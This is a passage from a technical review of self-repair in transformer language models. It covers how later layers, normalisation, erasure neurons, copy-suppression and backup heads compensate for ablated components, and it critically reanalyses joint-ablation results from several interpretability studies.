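With s = 1 this gives 50%, the square of the stroke researchers' correlation of 0.71, and with s = 0.29 it gives 92%. So the result at layer 23 is what we would see if the damage were unrelated to the size of the direct effect and varied about 0.29 times as much.

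The compensation is still real. If later layers never responded, T would equal D on every prompt and C would always be zero. When the damage T varies much less than the direct effect D, this shows that later layers are making up for the loss. But that alone produces a close fit between C and D, so the fit is not separate evidence of a mechanism that measures the loss and responds in proportion.

### What the slope adds

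The slope of the fitted line is more informative. Because C = D − T,

slope of C on D = 1 − slope of T on D

The slope is 0 if later layers do not respond at all and 1 if the damage is unrelated to the direct effect. McGrath and colleagues found slopes below 1 past layer 13, so prompts with a larger direct effect also tended to show more damage. With a slope of 0.7, each extra logit of direct effect would go with 0.3 logits of extra damage.

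In every row of the next table, D explains 92% of the variance in C, but how much of the variance in the damage it explains depends on the slope.

| Slope of C on D | Share of variance in damage that D explains |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 12% |
| 0.7 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 92% |

The 70% restoration estimate is for middle layers in general, so the third row is an illustration, not a result for layer 23. A slope of 0.7 also doesn't mean that 70% of the direct effect returns on average unless the fitted line passes close to the origin.

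*Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* recommends looking at the ratio of the two variances and the correlation between the original scores. For ablations, this would mean reporting how much the damage varies compared with the direct effect, and how closely the two are correlated. McGrath and colleagues report that the correlation was low in all but the late layers.

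The stroke paper also discusses Oldham's method, which correlates the sum of two scores with their difference. For an ablation, these are D + T and D − T, and their correlation is zero only when the damage and the direct effect have the same variance. In the example with s = 0.29, the correlation would be about 0.84, so this test would also detect the compensation.

Neither the slope nor Oldham's method can tell erasure from a backup, because both use only D and T.

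### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda asked whether self-repair also occurs on ordinary text and when a single head is ablated. They ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens of The Pile, its training data. For each head, they measured the direct effect on the logit of the correct next token. They then replaced the head's output with its output on other text and measured how much that logit changed.

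Self-repair, as Rushing and Nanda define it, is almost the same quantity as McGrath and colleagues' compensatory effect. But Rushing and Nanda calculate it by subtraction, so it includes changes in normalisation as well as the responses of later heads and MLPs.

They plotted each head's average direct effect against the average change in the logit, which avoids using the direct effect on both axes. For many heads, ablation lowered the logit by less than the head's direct effect. This was true even of some heads in the last layer, where only normalisation can respond. Other sizes of Pythia and models from other families, including GPT-2 and Llama, gave similar results. The repair was generally incomplete, so ablating these heads still lowered the logit by a small but noticeable amount.

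Self-repair also varies a lot between tokens, which is hidden when results are averaged. Rushing and Nanda examined 5,000 tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. Two heads, L22H11 and L20H6, seemed to be repaired on average, but on single tokens the repair was often far smaller or far larger than the direct effect. When the repair was larger, removing a helpful head improved the prediction. Sometimes the repair was negative because later components did worse without the head, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage.

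A third head, L20H14, had sizeable direct effects, but they showed no clear relation to the change in the logit. Rushing and Nanda suggest that its direct effect may be almost fully repaired, which would mean a slope of C on D close to 1 in the notation above.

They conclude that self-repair does not follow a simple rule, such as all late heads being 70% repaired. McGrath and colleagues report a similar figure, but it describes whole layers on factual prompts, so it does not contradict this conclusion. Their figure is still a poor guide to the effect of removing a particular head while the model processes a particular sentence.

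### The effect of choosing tokens with a high direct effect

To compare models, Rushing and Nanda averaged each head's self-repair over the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was highest, because a head tends to matter on only a few tokens and an average over all tokens would mostly measure noise. But selecting tokens this way also affects the result.

Suppose a later component cancels 40% of whatever a head writes, whether or not that output helps. When the head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3, which counts as a repair of +0.2. When the head adds −0.5, the repair is −0.2. If both happen equally often, the average repair is zero. The top 2% of tokens would include only cases where the head helps, so they would show a clear positive repair. On those tokens alone, the cancellation would look like a mechanism for protecting correct answers.

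Selecting examples where a head strongly supports the correct token can also inflate the part of self-repair that comes from normalisation. Rushing and Nanda explain that other components probably support the token in these examples too. The head's output then points in much the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, so removing it shrinks the stream more, and normalisation scales up the remaining contributions more.

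The Pythia-1B averages cover all one million tokens and also show repair, so the basic finding doesn't depend on this selection, though the size of the repair probably does. Reporting the same averages for tokens with typical and negative direct effects would show whether the response occurs only when the removed component was helping.

McGrath and colleagues' choice of token probably creates the opposite bias. They followed the token that the intact model ranked highest, which it did partly because many layers happened to support that token on that prompt. If an ablation merely scrambled the later layers, their support for the token would tend to fall, so the observed rise is harder to explain as random disturbance.

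### Does dropout cause self-repair?

Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 small has backup heads because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network's activity. This would favor networks in which other parts can make up for a missing one.

Some evidence suggests that dropout makes components easier to remove. *Rethinking the Value of Transformer Components* (2020) trained translation models from scratch with dropout rates of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Higher rates left more components that could be removed without harming performance. More training data had the opposite effect. But the study measured only performance, so the models trained with more dropout could have had more surplus capacity, more self-repair or both.

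McGrath and colleagues say their results disprove the dropout hypothesis, because DeepMind trained the Chinchilla model they studied without dropout or the related practice of skipping whole layers. The results do show that self-repair can develop without dropout, but dropout may still have played a part in GPT-2 small or affect how much repair occurs. And since much of the response in Chinchilla came from MLPs that stopped suppressing the answer, the result is less informative about the recruited backups that Wang and colleagues were trying to explain.

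A comment in the discussion of *A walkthrough of interpretability in the wild w authors*, a video about the IOI study, describes a test on GPT-Neo. Another commenter recalls that this model, similar in size to GPT-2 small, was trained without dropout. The experimenter gave GPT-Neo ten random tokens followed by the same ten again. Four heads in layer 6 attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time, which helps predict the repetition. Ablating L6H1 made the predictions worse, while ablating L6H0, L6H6 or L6H11 made them better. But after L6H1 was ablated, ablating the other three too made the predictions worse still.

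The same three heads hurt the predictions while L6H1 was working and helped once it was removed, much as L10H7 worked against the right name on the IOI task until the name movers were removed. The commenter had the impression that models trained without dropout still compensate, but less. The experiment supports the claim that they compensate, but showing that they compensate less would require a comparison with a similar model trained with dropout. Other people in the discussion also point out that GPT-Neo is unusual in several ways. A better test would train the same architecture with and without dropout, as *Rethinking the Value of Transformer Components* did, and then measure how the surviving components respond.

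### Other explanations of its origin

If dropout isn't necessary, something else must produce self-repair. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may occasionally break a component, which would favor networks that still work without it. They call this "natural dropout". Michel and colleagues found that heads become removable during training. In a small translation model, most heads mattered about equally in the first two passes through the data. From the tenth pass onwards, they could remove up to 40% of the heads while the model kept at least 85% of its score. But this result gives no evidence that components broke earlier in training.

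Rushing and Nanda prefer the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer's updates tend to improve a draft of the final prediction held in the residual stream. Several heads can do the same job, and the earliest one to detect that it is needed does it and signals that it is done. Ablating that head removes the signal, so a later head does the job instead, even though no component exists to repair another.

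One test gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers read, and the backups then began to move names. This fits the hypothesis that the missing signal activates the backups, but does not establish it, because the swap also removes the contributions of every layer in between.

In another experiment, researchers fed heads' own outputs back into their inputs. Some heads, including L21H1 in GPT-2 medium, then contributed less, as would happen if their output signaled to later heads that the task was already done. Other heads contributed more.

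Rushing and Nanda also list evidence against the hypothesis. Some tasks need several heads to work in sequence, which is hard to reconcile with many heads each improving a draft independently. They also had the impression that induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, are not repaired. The four GPT-Neo heads are induction heads and seemed to compensate for one another, so that exception may not hold in every model.

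## Experiments that freeze the response to find what carries it

A later head can contribute more after an ablation even if the surviving answer doesn't depend on the increase. To test whether the answer depends on it, researchers freeze the head, as in the toy networks, and check whether the margin falls further.

Rushing and Nanda froze everything after an ablated head except the normalisation scale, and part of the lost logit still came back. To divide up the full response, they let everything run and recorded how much each later component's direct effect changed:

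self-repair = change in later heads + change in later MLPs + effect of normalisation

They obtained the last term by subtraction, so the shares add up exactly. The shares show which contributions changed, but not how far the answer would have fallen if one of those contributions had stayed fixed, because other components might have responded to that as well.

### Repair by rescaling

Let r be the final residual stream, w the row for the right answer, and S the scale that normalisation divides by, which is proportional to the length of r. The answer's logit is then w·r/S. Now ablate a head in the last layer of a Pythia model. Attention and MLP run side by side in these models, so only normalisation comes after the head. The ablation changes r by Δh and the scale from S to S′:

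new logit = w·(r + Δh)/S′ = (S/S′) × (logit + ΔDE)

ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect, measured at the old scale. Subtracting the old logit gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose the answer's logit is 10 above the vocabulary average and the head contributes 0.5 to that. If removing the head shrinks the stream by 2%, the new logit is 9.5/0.98 = 9.69. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so rescaling has repaired 0.19. If the stream shrinks by 5%, which Rushing and Nanda consider unsurprising for a last-layer head, the new logit is 9.5/0.95 = 10, so rescaling has repaired the full 0.5 even though no head or MLP has changed its output.

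Removing the head's output can shrink the stream even when the two are only weakly aligned. If the output is a tenth as long as the stream, a cosine similarity just above 0.05 is enough, and removal at a similarity of 0.5 shrinks the stream by about 5%.

Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio S/S′ for head L11H2 of Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was highest. The ratio was above one on 90.66% of these tokens with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

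Across models and layers, they estimate that normalisation restores roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, but they warn against treating the figure as precise. Dividing by direct effects close to zero gave extreme values, so they used only the top 2% of tokens and limited each token's share to between 0 and 100%. After this, an average of 30% could mean that every token recovers 30%, or that 30% of tokens recover everything and the rest nothing. Elsewhere they describe the figure as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. If 60% of a head's direct effect is recovered in total, 30% of the direct effect is half of the self-repair.

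In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) subtracted the output of each head in GPT-2 small from the final stream, renormalised, and compared the actual change in the logit with the head's direct effect at a fixed scale. The difference is the normalisation effect in the formula above, and its average size was 49% of the actual change. This average ignores sign, so it includes cases where rescaling made the loss worse.

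Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work with a fixed scale, which made their predictions slightly worse. If the ablation experiments were repeated on these models, any repair could not come from rescaling, although fine-tuning may also have changed the other sources of repair.

Rescaling matters less for a margin between two answers, because it multiplies both logits. With the same head and a 2% shrinkage, it restores only 0.06 logits of a 3.56-logit IOI margin. Gupta and colleagues found that normalisation restored at most 0.21 logits in GPT-2 XL, and Ahmad and colleagues attribute to it at most 4.5% of the response they audited. When Gong and colleagues fixed every normalisation scale in GPT-2 small, the documented backups kept 81% of their growth in conditional co-ablation score, which measures how much more a head matters once the name movers are ablated. Most of the repair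 on IOI must therefore come from components that respond to the ablation.

### Erasure neurons

McGrath and colleagues had traced much of the repair in Chinchilla to MLP layers that opposed the answer less after an ablation. Rushing and Nanda examined individual neurons. They ablated L10H11, a head just before the final MLP in Pythia-160M, and selected the tokens on which that MLP repaired the most. For each token, they found the neuron whose contribution to the correct token's logit rose the most. This neuron usually lowered the logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterwards. Because the MLP as a whole nearly always supported the correct token, this change could not have been seen from its total contribution.

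A few such neurons can account for a large share of the repair. The final MLP of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, yet on over 40% of the tokens examined, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of L30H8's direct effect. The tokens examined were again the 2% where the head's direct effect was highest.

Different neurons repaired L10H11 on different tokens. For each of the tokens where L10H11 was repaired most, Rushing and Nanda listed the ten neurons that contributed most to the repair. No neuron was listed for more than 16% of these tokens. They suggest that different neurons suppress different kinds of words, so the neurons that respond depend on what the ablated head was promoting.

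A few neurons explain the total less neatly than these rankings suggest. About 40% of the neurons in the layer shifted slightly, in both directions, and the largest rises can add up to more than the whole repair because falls in other neurons cancel part of them. Picking the largest of thousands of changes would also turn up some large rises by chance. The negative contributions before the ablation are better evidence of release than the size of the rises, though in Llama-7B only the top-ranked neuron was typically negative.

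### Copy-suppression heads

Some attention heads show the same kind of release. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied L10H7, one of the two negative name movers in GPT-2 small. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. L10H7 attends back to the first "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

The head's weights fit this description. When McDougall and colleagues fed it the direction that predicts a given token, it attended most strongly to that token for 95.72% of the vocabulary. When it attended to a token, that token was among the ten it suppressed most in 84.70% of cases. Deleting everything the head did except copy suppression preserved 76.9% of its effect on predictions over ordinary web text.

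On IOI, the name movers predict "Mary", so the negative heads attend to "Mary" and suppress it. McDougall and colleagues replaced only the input these heads receive from the name movers, using values from sentences with unrelated names. The heads then attended almost equally to both names, so their suppression of "Mary" depends on the name movers' output.

When McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers, the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total change in all later heads' contributions. This may help explain a result from Gong and colleagues, in which heads outside the documented backups supplied 1.17 of the 2.28 logits that surviving heads gained. If the two negative heads also supplied 39% of those 2.28 logits, they would account for about 0.89 of the 1.17. This is only a rough estimate because the ablations differed.

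Backup heads react in the opposite way. The name movers' output makes them attend less to "Mary", so they attend to it more when that output is removed. McDougall and colleagues edited the later heads' input to remove only the part of that output that directly raises the logit for "Mary". Most backup heads hardly changed, so some other part of the output must control them.

One fixed rule can produce both release and replacement. L11H10, the other negative head, also suppresses whatever the stream currently predicts. Ablating a name mover leaves L11H10 less to suppress, so it suppresses less, but ablating L10H7 leaves the overconfident prediction in the stream, and L11H10 suppresses it more. L11H10 then replaces L10H7's suppression, as a Hydra effect requires, without any mechanism specific to damage.

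### Freezing the eight documented backups

Gong and colleagues tested whether the backups' response matters to the IOI answer. With the three name movers removed, the margin was 2.29. When they also froze the eight documented backups at the end of the sentence, the margin fell by a further 0.57 (± 0.09 across four samples of prompts).

This shows that the answer depends partly on those heads changing, but that most of the repair doesn't depend on them. The name movers had contributed 2.52 logits, so without any response the margin would have been about 0.06. With the backups frozen, it was still about 1.72.

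The backups' direct contributions had risen by 1.11 logits, about twice the 0.57 lost when they were frozen, so that loss does not measure their share of the repair either. Other components presumably responded to the freezing and compensated for much of the difference.

Gong and colleagues froze other sets of eight heads for comparison:

| Frozen set | Further loss of margin |
|---|---|
| Documented backups | 0.57 ± 0.09 |
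| Heads with the highest conditional co-ablation scores | 0.90 ± 0.07 |
| Heads ranked highest by a gradient method | 1.36 ± 0.03 |
| Heads most active together with the name movers | 1.97 ± 0.06 |
| Random heads | 0.27 ± 0.37 |

Freezing the set chosen by the gradient method caused a loss more than twice as large, even though the set contained none of the documented backups. Suppressing heads may explain some of the large losses, because freezing one at its undamaged output restores its suppression. Freezing another set, chosen by how much each head's direct contribution had risen, caused a loss of 1.62. This set repeatedly included L10H7. As in the toy networks, a loss after freezing can therefore reflect either new support or release from suppression.

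The random sets are a weak control. The name movers sit in layers 9 and 10, counting from zero, so only heads in the last two layers can respond to their loss. About one in six of the remaining heads are in those layers, and freezing any of the others has no effect. Random sets drawn from the last two layers would be a fairer comparison. L9H7, one of the documented backups, is also too early to respond.

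### How repair changes with model size

Gupta and colleagues combined freezing with their division of repair into release, backup and normalisation. They studied six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They used 1,000 IOI prompts to choose ablations of name-retrieving heads that would remove a similar direct contribution from each model, then measured the response on 2,000 new prompts.

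They also repeated the ablations with the backups frozen, and again with both the backups and the copy-suppression heads frozen. "Backups" here means the smallest set of heads that covered 90% of the positive attention response on the first prompts. All values are in logits, and negative damage means the margin rose.

| Pythia model | Removed | Release | Other heads | MLPs and normalisation | Damage | Damage, backups frozen | Damage, both frozen |
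|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.11 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.04 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The three smaller models repaired the whole loss, while in the three larger ones 54% to 68% of it reached the output. Gupta and colleagues conclude that larger models repair less, but in this table the change looks more like a sudden drop between 1.4B and 2.8B than a steady decline. The mechanism also differs among the smaller models, with release accounting for most of the repair at 410M and other heads for nearly all of it at 1B and 1.4B.

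Release can't exceed the suppression already present, which was about 1.1 logits at 410M and 0.2 at 12B. Gupta and colleagues suggest that smaller models favor the answer too strongly in their middle layers and that later suppression corrects this. In the four smaller models, the margin read from the middle layers rises above its final value. But this overshoot depends on the measure, and it disappears when they compare the answer with the average of the other tokens instead of with the other name.

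The frozen runs show that a small net response can include a large protective one. In the 12B model, the surviving heads outside the copy-suppression group gained only 0.07 logits in total, but freezing 34 of them increased the damage by 0.30. Changes in other heads may have offset the protective effect of these 34.

At 1B the reverse happened. A single head met the 90% criterion, and other heads gained 1.11 logits, yet freezing that head increased the damage by only 0.10. Freezing the copy-suppression heads as well added another 0.94. The backup head's growth probably gave the copy-suppression heads a signal to suppress, so they hardly changed in the ordinary run. With the backup head frozen, their suppression could fall and compensate instead. The near-zero release at 1B therefore doesn't mean that the model couldn't repair itself by release.

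When Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of name-retrieving heads to four bits, the share of the lost contribution that reached the output also rose with model size, from 41% in OPT-125M to 98% in OPT-6.7B. In Pythia it rose from 55% to 91%, with some variation in between. Llama 3.1 8B also repaired itself, but they tested only one size. All these results come from IOI prompts, and the Pythia error bars cover variation between prompts, not between separately trained models of the same size.

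A path cut gives more direct evidence that backup and copy suppression are different. Gupta and colleagues removed the name-retrieving heads' output only from the input of selected later heads in Pythia, instead of ablating it everywhere. The copy-suppression heads opposed the answer less, as they had after full ablation. The backup heads, which had contributed more after full ablation, changed little or contributed slightly less.

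So the suppressors respond to the retrieved signal itself, and the backups seem to respond to changes that reach them through other components. But McDougall and colleagues' analysis of GPT-2 small's weights suggests that its name movers act on backups directly, so the route may differ between models.

### Iterative inference

The iterative inference hypothesis holds that each layer improves a draft of the prediction. On this view, an ablation leaves a worse draft, so later layers have more to correct. This could explain why backups respond, even if training did not prepare them for damage.

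Some evidence for the hypothesis comes from outside work on self-repair. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted layers or swapped neighbouring ones, and the models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy without retraining. Models with more layers were more robust. These results are easier to explain if neighbouring layers make similar small improvements than if each layer needs an exact input from the one before.

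*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models contribute much less than those in the first half, and that skipping them does less harm. The paper also mapped a shallow model's residual stream onto a deeper one's and found that layers at the same relative depth matched best. It concludes that deeper models spread the same computation over more layers and make finer adjustments.

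Without this independent evidence, the argument can become circular. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) cites self-repair as support for iterative inference, while Rushing and Nanda use iterative inference to explain self-repair.

A model's survival after a deletion is weaker evidence than it seems, because spare capacity would also explain it. Lad and colleagues propose four stages of processing, from combining word pieces to sharpening the final prediction. Refinement is only one of these stages, which suggests that layers from different parts of a model aren't interchangeable.

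The experiments on backup heads are evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which backups read the draft prediction and activate when the answer is missing. If that were true, removing the answer's direction from the name movers' signal should activate them, but in GPT-2 small it mostly didn't. A separate signal that the task is done could still control the backups. In Pythia, that signal would have to travel through other components, because cutting the direct path did not activate the backups.

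Lad and colleagues found more robustness in models with more layers, while Gupta and colleagues found less repair in larger models. Both findings can be true, because the first concerns accuracy after losing a layer and the second concerns the recovery of a particular head's contribution. Robustness to losing layers therefore isn't good evidence about what repairs a head.

### Repair as a by-product of unnatural states

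Rushing and Nanda also consider that self-repair may be incidental. An ablation can put a model into an internal state that no input would produce, and training gives no reason to expect sensible behavior there. They first assumed that self-repair was a purposeful mechanism, then found that part of it came from arithmetic in the normalisation. They suspect that other cases may also be incidental.

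*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily such states arise. Suppose a layer's natural states fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from the state (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc although each coordinate came from a natural state. Resample ablation carries the same risk, because it combines one component's output from one text with everything else from another. Grant and colleagues also found that three common interventions in real models all moved internal states away from their natural distribution.

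Whether this shift matters depends on the claim. Grant and colleagues call a shift harmless if later computation ignores it, and "pernicious" if it activates pathways that natural inputs do not. If a backup head worked only after ablations, the shift that activated it would be pernicious, and the head's response would be weak evidence of how the model normally works.

This objection applies to some mechanisms more than others. L10H7 suppresses copying on ordinary text, so the release of that suppression after ablation follows from something the head already does. Some backup heads move names on ordinary text, so ablation probably didn't create that ability, though ablation could still activate it in the wrong circumstances. The objection is compatible with iterative inference, since under both, repair is a side effect of something else.

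Freezing has the same problem because it combines some heads' undamaged outputs with a damaged stream. In Pythia-2.8B, freezing the backup heads raised the damage to 1.32 logits, although the ablation had removed only 0.89. The frozen heads may have been supplying information that later components needed, or the mixture may have disrupted those components.

Rushing and Nanda recommend fixing the normalisation scale, changing only selected paths, or avoiding zero ablation. Both sets of freezing experiments on IOI used zero ablation, so repeating them with resampled outputs would be a useful check.

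## Experiments that remove several components together

Freezing tests heads that someone has already singled out. Joint ablation can help to find them, because components that can replace each other should do more damage together than their separate damages suggest. In its simplest form, the experiment ablates A alone, B alone and then both:

interaction contrast = damage(A and B) − damage(A) − damage(B)

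This is the joint-ablation interaction of the toy networks, where it was 0 for surplus, 1 for erasure and 2 for both backups. Researchers disagree about which sign indicates redundancy, partly because that depends on whether an experiment removes or adds components.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen et al., 2025) describes circuits in terms of three gates. An OR gate gives its full output if either input works, and an AND gate needs both. In an ADDER gate, each input supplies a share of the output, here one half.

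| Gate | Damage from removing A, B, both | Contrast | Gain from adding A, B, both | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0, 0, 1 | +1 | 1, 1, 1 | −1 |
| AND | 1, 1, 1 | −1 | 0, 0, 1 | +1 |
| ADDER | ½, ½, 1 | 0 | ½, ½, 1 | 0 |

Removing one input of an intact OR gate leaves the output unchanged, but removing both eliminates it, so the joint damage is larger than the sum of the separate damages. If both inputs are missing at the start, restoring either one brings back the whole output. Counting the full output as 1, the separate gains then add up to 2, while the joint gain is 1.

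With two components, the two contrasts are always mirror images, because they combine the same four outputs. Let F₁₁ be the output with both components, F₁₀ and F₀₁ the outputs with one, and F₀₀ the output with neither:

contrast for removal = F₁₀ + F₀₁ − F₁₁ − F₀₀

contrast for addition = F₁₁ + F₀₀ − F₁₀ − F₀₁

The interaction that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured has the same form as the contrast for addition, so it was negative for name movers with overlapping functions.

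With three or more components, the contrasts for removing and adding them are not always equal and opposite. Suppose an output needs any two of three inputs. Removing one input does no damage and removing all three does damage of 1, so the removal contrast is +1. Starting with no inputs, adding one gains nothing and adding all three gains 1, so the addition contrast is also +1.

A search that only removes or only restores components can miss some of them. Removing one component at a time reveals the inputs of an AND gate but not those of an OR gate, and restoring one at a time does the reverse. According to Gong and colleagues, Chen and colleagues showed that standard methods can omit redundant, OR-like paths, and combined removal and restoration to recover them.

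### The opposite sign in a particle-physics model

Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a small transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced by collisions, by whether they came from a top quark. They masked six important heads singly and in all 15 pairs, and measured how much the margin between the two classes fell. For several pairs, masking both heads reduced the margin by far less than the sum of the drops from masking each alone. They interpret this as redundancy, reasoning that when one head is masked the other partly compensates.

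In a removal experiment, compensation keeps the damage from removing each head alone small, so the joint damage should exceed the sum of the single damages. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* takes joint damage above the sum as evidence of redundancy. Joint damage below the sum more likely indicates an AND-like dependence, in which one head depends on the other's output, so removing one leaves the other with less to contribute. Interpreting a joint effect below the sum as redundancy would suit an experiment that adds heads.

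The four most negative contrasts have a further problem. We can work out each head's single damage from the sums that Rai and Ganguly list:

| Pair | Stronger head alone | Weaker head alone | Both heads | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0H1 and L0H2 | 1.51 | 0.73 | 0.73 | −1.51 |
| L1H3 and L1H0 | 1.50 | 0.74 | 0.74 | −1.50 |
| L1H3 and L1H1 | 1.50 | 0.64 | 0.64 | −1.50 |
| L1H0 and L1H1 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.64 | −0.74 |

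In every row, the joint damage is within 0.001 of the damage from ablating the weaker head alone. These are the only four pairs in which both heads are in the same layer, and none of the other eleven pairs shows such a match. One match could be chance, but four suggest that the code masked only one head of each pair. Until the ablations are repeated, the four contrasts are not good evidence for either interpretation.

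The pairs from different layers fit the AND interpretation. L0H1, in the first layer, has contrasts between −0.31 and −0.44 with the four later heads. For example, masking L1H3 has an effect of 1.50 in the intact model but only 1.06 after L0H1 is removed. Path patching also supports this interpretation, because L0H1 changed the outputs of the later heads more than L0H2 did. The other seven pairs are close to additive.

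Rai and Ganguly also ran an experiment in which their interpretation could hold. They masked all 16 heads and restored the six one by one, measuring the AUC, which is the chance that the model scores a random top-quark jet above a random jet of the other kind. Restoring L0H1 alone gave an AUC of 0.868. L0H2, whose average output points in nearly the same direction as L0H1's, was restored fourth and raised the AUC only from 0.905 to 0.909. We would expect such a small gain if L0H1 already supplied the same information, but to calculate a contrast we would also need the gain from restoring L0H2 without L0H1.

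### Accuracy can create or hide an interaction

*Hidden Heroes* finds the right sign, but its measure of damage causes difficulties. The study trained ten four-layer models to sort integers, tested them on longer lists than those in training, and counted a list as correct only if every number was in place. "Gradient Bloats" are components that rank much higher by gradient size than by the damage caused by ablating them alone.

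The paper finds that removing these heads together causes a loss fourteen times as large as removing one. The ratio is smaller if we compare the joint loss with the sum of the single losses. The ten models had about 3.5 such heads each. If the joint ablation removed all of them, the single losses would add up to about 11 points, and the joint loss of 43.8 points would be about four times that. If it removed two per model, as in the paper's main comparison of component types, the joint loss would be about seven times the sum.

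The models also differed a great deal. Two lost all their accuracy. In another, the joint loss was 14 points and the average single loss was 9, so the single losses of even two components would add up to 18, which makes the contrast negative. Selection may also inflate the average factor, because a component whose removal happened to do little damage was more likely to count as a Bloat.

A positive contrast in accuracy doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that the components compensate for one another, because it can occur without any component responding. In the surplus network, the answer stays correct unless A and B are both removed, so the contrast in accuracy is +1 although neither component changes. In the backup networks, C keeps the answer correct even when A and B are both removed, so the contrast in accuracy is 0 although B had replaced everything that A supplied. The contrast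 in the margin correctly reflects whether components compensate in both cases, since it is 0 for the surplus network and 2 for the backup networks.

### Removing a community of copying heads

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, sorted the heads of GPT-2 small into communities without running any text through the model. Wang grouped the heads by how well the directions each head writes to match the directions that later heads read from. One community of 30 heads contained all five of the model's main induction heads.

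Wang tested it on 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. A model that can copy predicts the second block much better than the first, and this difference is the induction gain. The table gives the percentage of this gain that mean ablation removed. The contrasts are calculated from the other columns, and the controls are random groups with roughly the same number of heads in each layer.

| Model | Five induction heads | Rest of community | Whole community | Contrast | Control |
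|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 60.8 | 72.9 | 94.7 | −39.0 | 2.9 |
| GPT-2 medium | 4.7 | 75.4 | 93.4 | +13.3 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2 large | 3.6 | 102.0 | 108.5 | +2.9 | 20.3 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 63.7 | 100.5 | 101.3 | −62.9 | 97.1 |

Values above 100 mean that the model predicted the copy worse than the original block.

Wang writes that ablating the whole community destroys far more copying than ablating its parts separately does in total, and treats this as a sign of redundancy. That could be true of a finer division, since most of the heads have almost no effect when ablated alone. But for the division in the table, the joint effect in GPT-2 small is smaller than the sum of the separate effects. This negative contrast has two likely causes. First, ablating either part alone removes more than half of the copying, so the joint effect is unlikely to equal the sum. Second, the rest of the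 community includes L4H11, a previous-token head that is, by Wang's measure, the strongest source of input to the induction heads, so copying needs both L4H11 and the induction heads, as in an AND gate.

GPT-2 medium fits the redundancy account better. Removing its five induction heads lowers performance by 4.7 points when the rest of the community is intact and by 18.0 points when the rest has already been removed. In GPT-Neo, removing random groups did almost as much damage as removing the community, so the result there isn't specific to the heads that Wang selected.

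### Adjacent layers that do less damage together

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Elastic-Depth Inference via Fixed-Prefix Layer Looping*, built a 24-layer language model called Accordion that can run each of layers 7 to 18 twice in a row. To see what the repetition contributes, they removed the output that a layer's second run adds to the residual stream and kept the first run. They measured the rise in prediction loss on 1,800 documents, reported here in thousandths of a nat per token (a nat is the standard unit of this loss).

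| Layers | Largest single damage | Sum of single damages | Joint damage | Joint damage as share of sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 8, 9 | 9.07 | 24.65 | 8.07 | 33% |
| 10, 11, 12 | 7.28 | 19.79 | 3.61 | 18% |
| 13, 14, 15 | 4.28 | 8.00 | 1.23 | 15% |
| 16, 17, 18 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 29% |
| 7, 11, 15 | 7.94 | 16.32 | 16.49 | 101% |
| 8, 12, 16 | 9.07 | 15.27 | 15.81 | 103% |
| 9, 13, 17 | 7.64 | 12.15 | 12.19 | 100% |
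| 10, 14, 18 | 7.28 | 9.56 | 9.13 | 96% |

The spaced layers behave like an ADDER gate. In each adjacent group, removing one layer's second run does a lot of damage, but removing all three second runs together does less damage than removing the most important one alone. The joint damage is only 15% to 33% of the sum of the individual damages. This differs from redundancy, where removing one layer does little damage and removing several together does a lot.

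An AND gate can't explain this either, because removing both of its inputs does the same damage as removing one. Some of the remaining writes must become harmful when a neighbouring write is missing. This happens even within layer 8, where removing the second output of the feed-forward part caused damage of 10.23, and removing the attention output as well reduced the damage to 9.07. This could be because neighbouring writes partly correct each other, as Patrawala and colleagues found for whole layers in other models.

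Training may also play a part. Accordion was trained with the first 0, 3, 6, 9 or 12 of these layers repeated, so removing the second runs of layers 16 to 18 leaves a configuration it saw in training. Removing any of the other three adjacent groups does not, yet two of them have even lower ratios.

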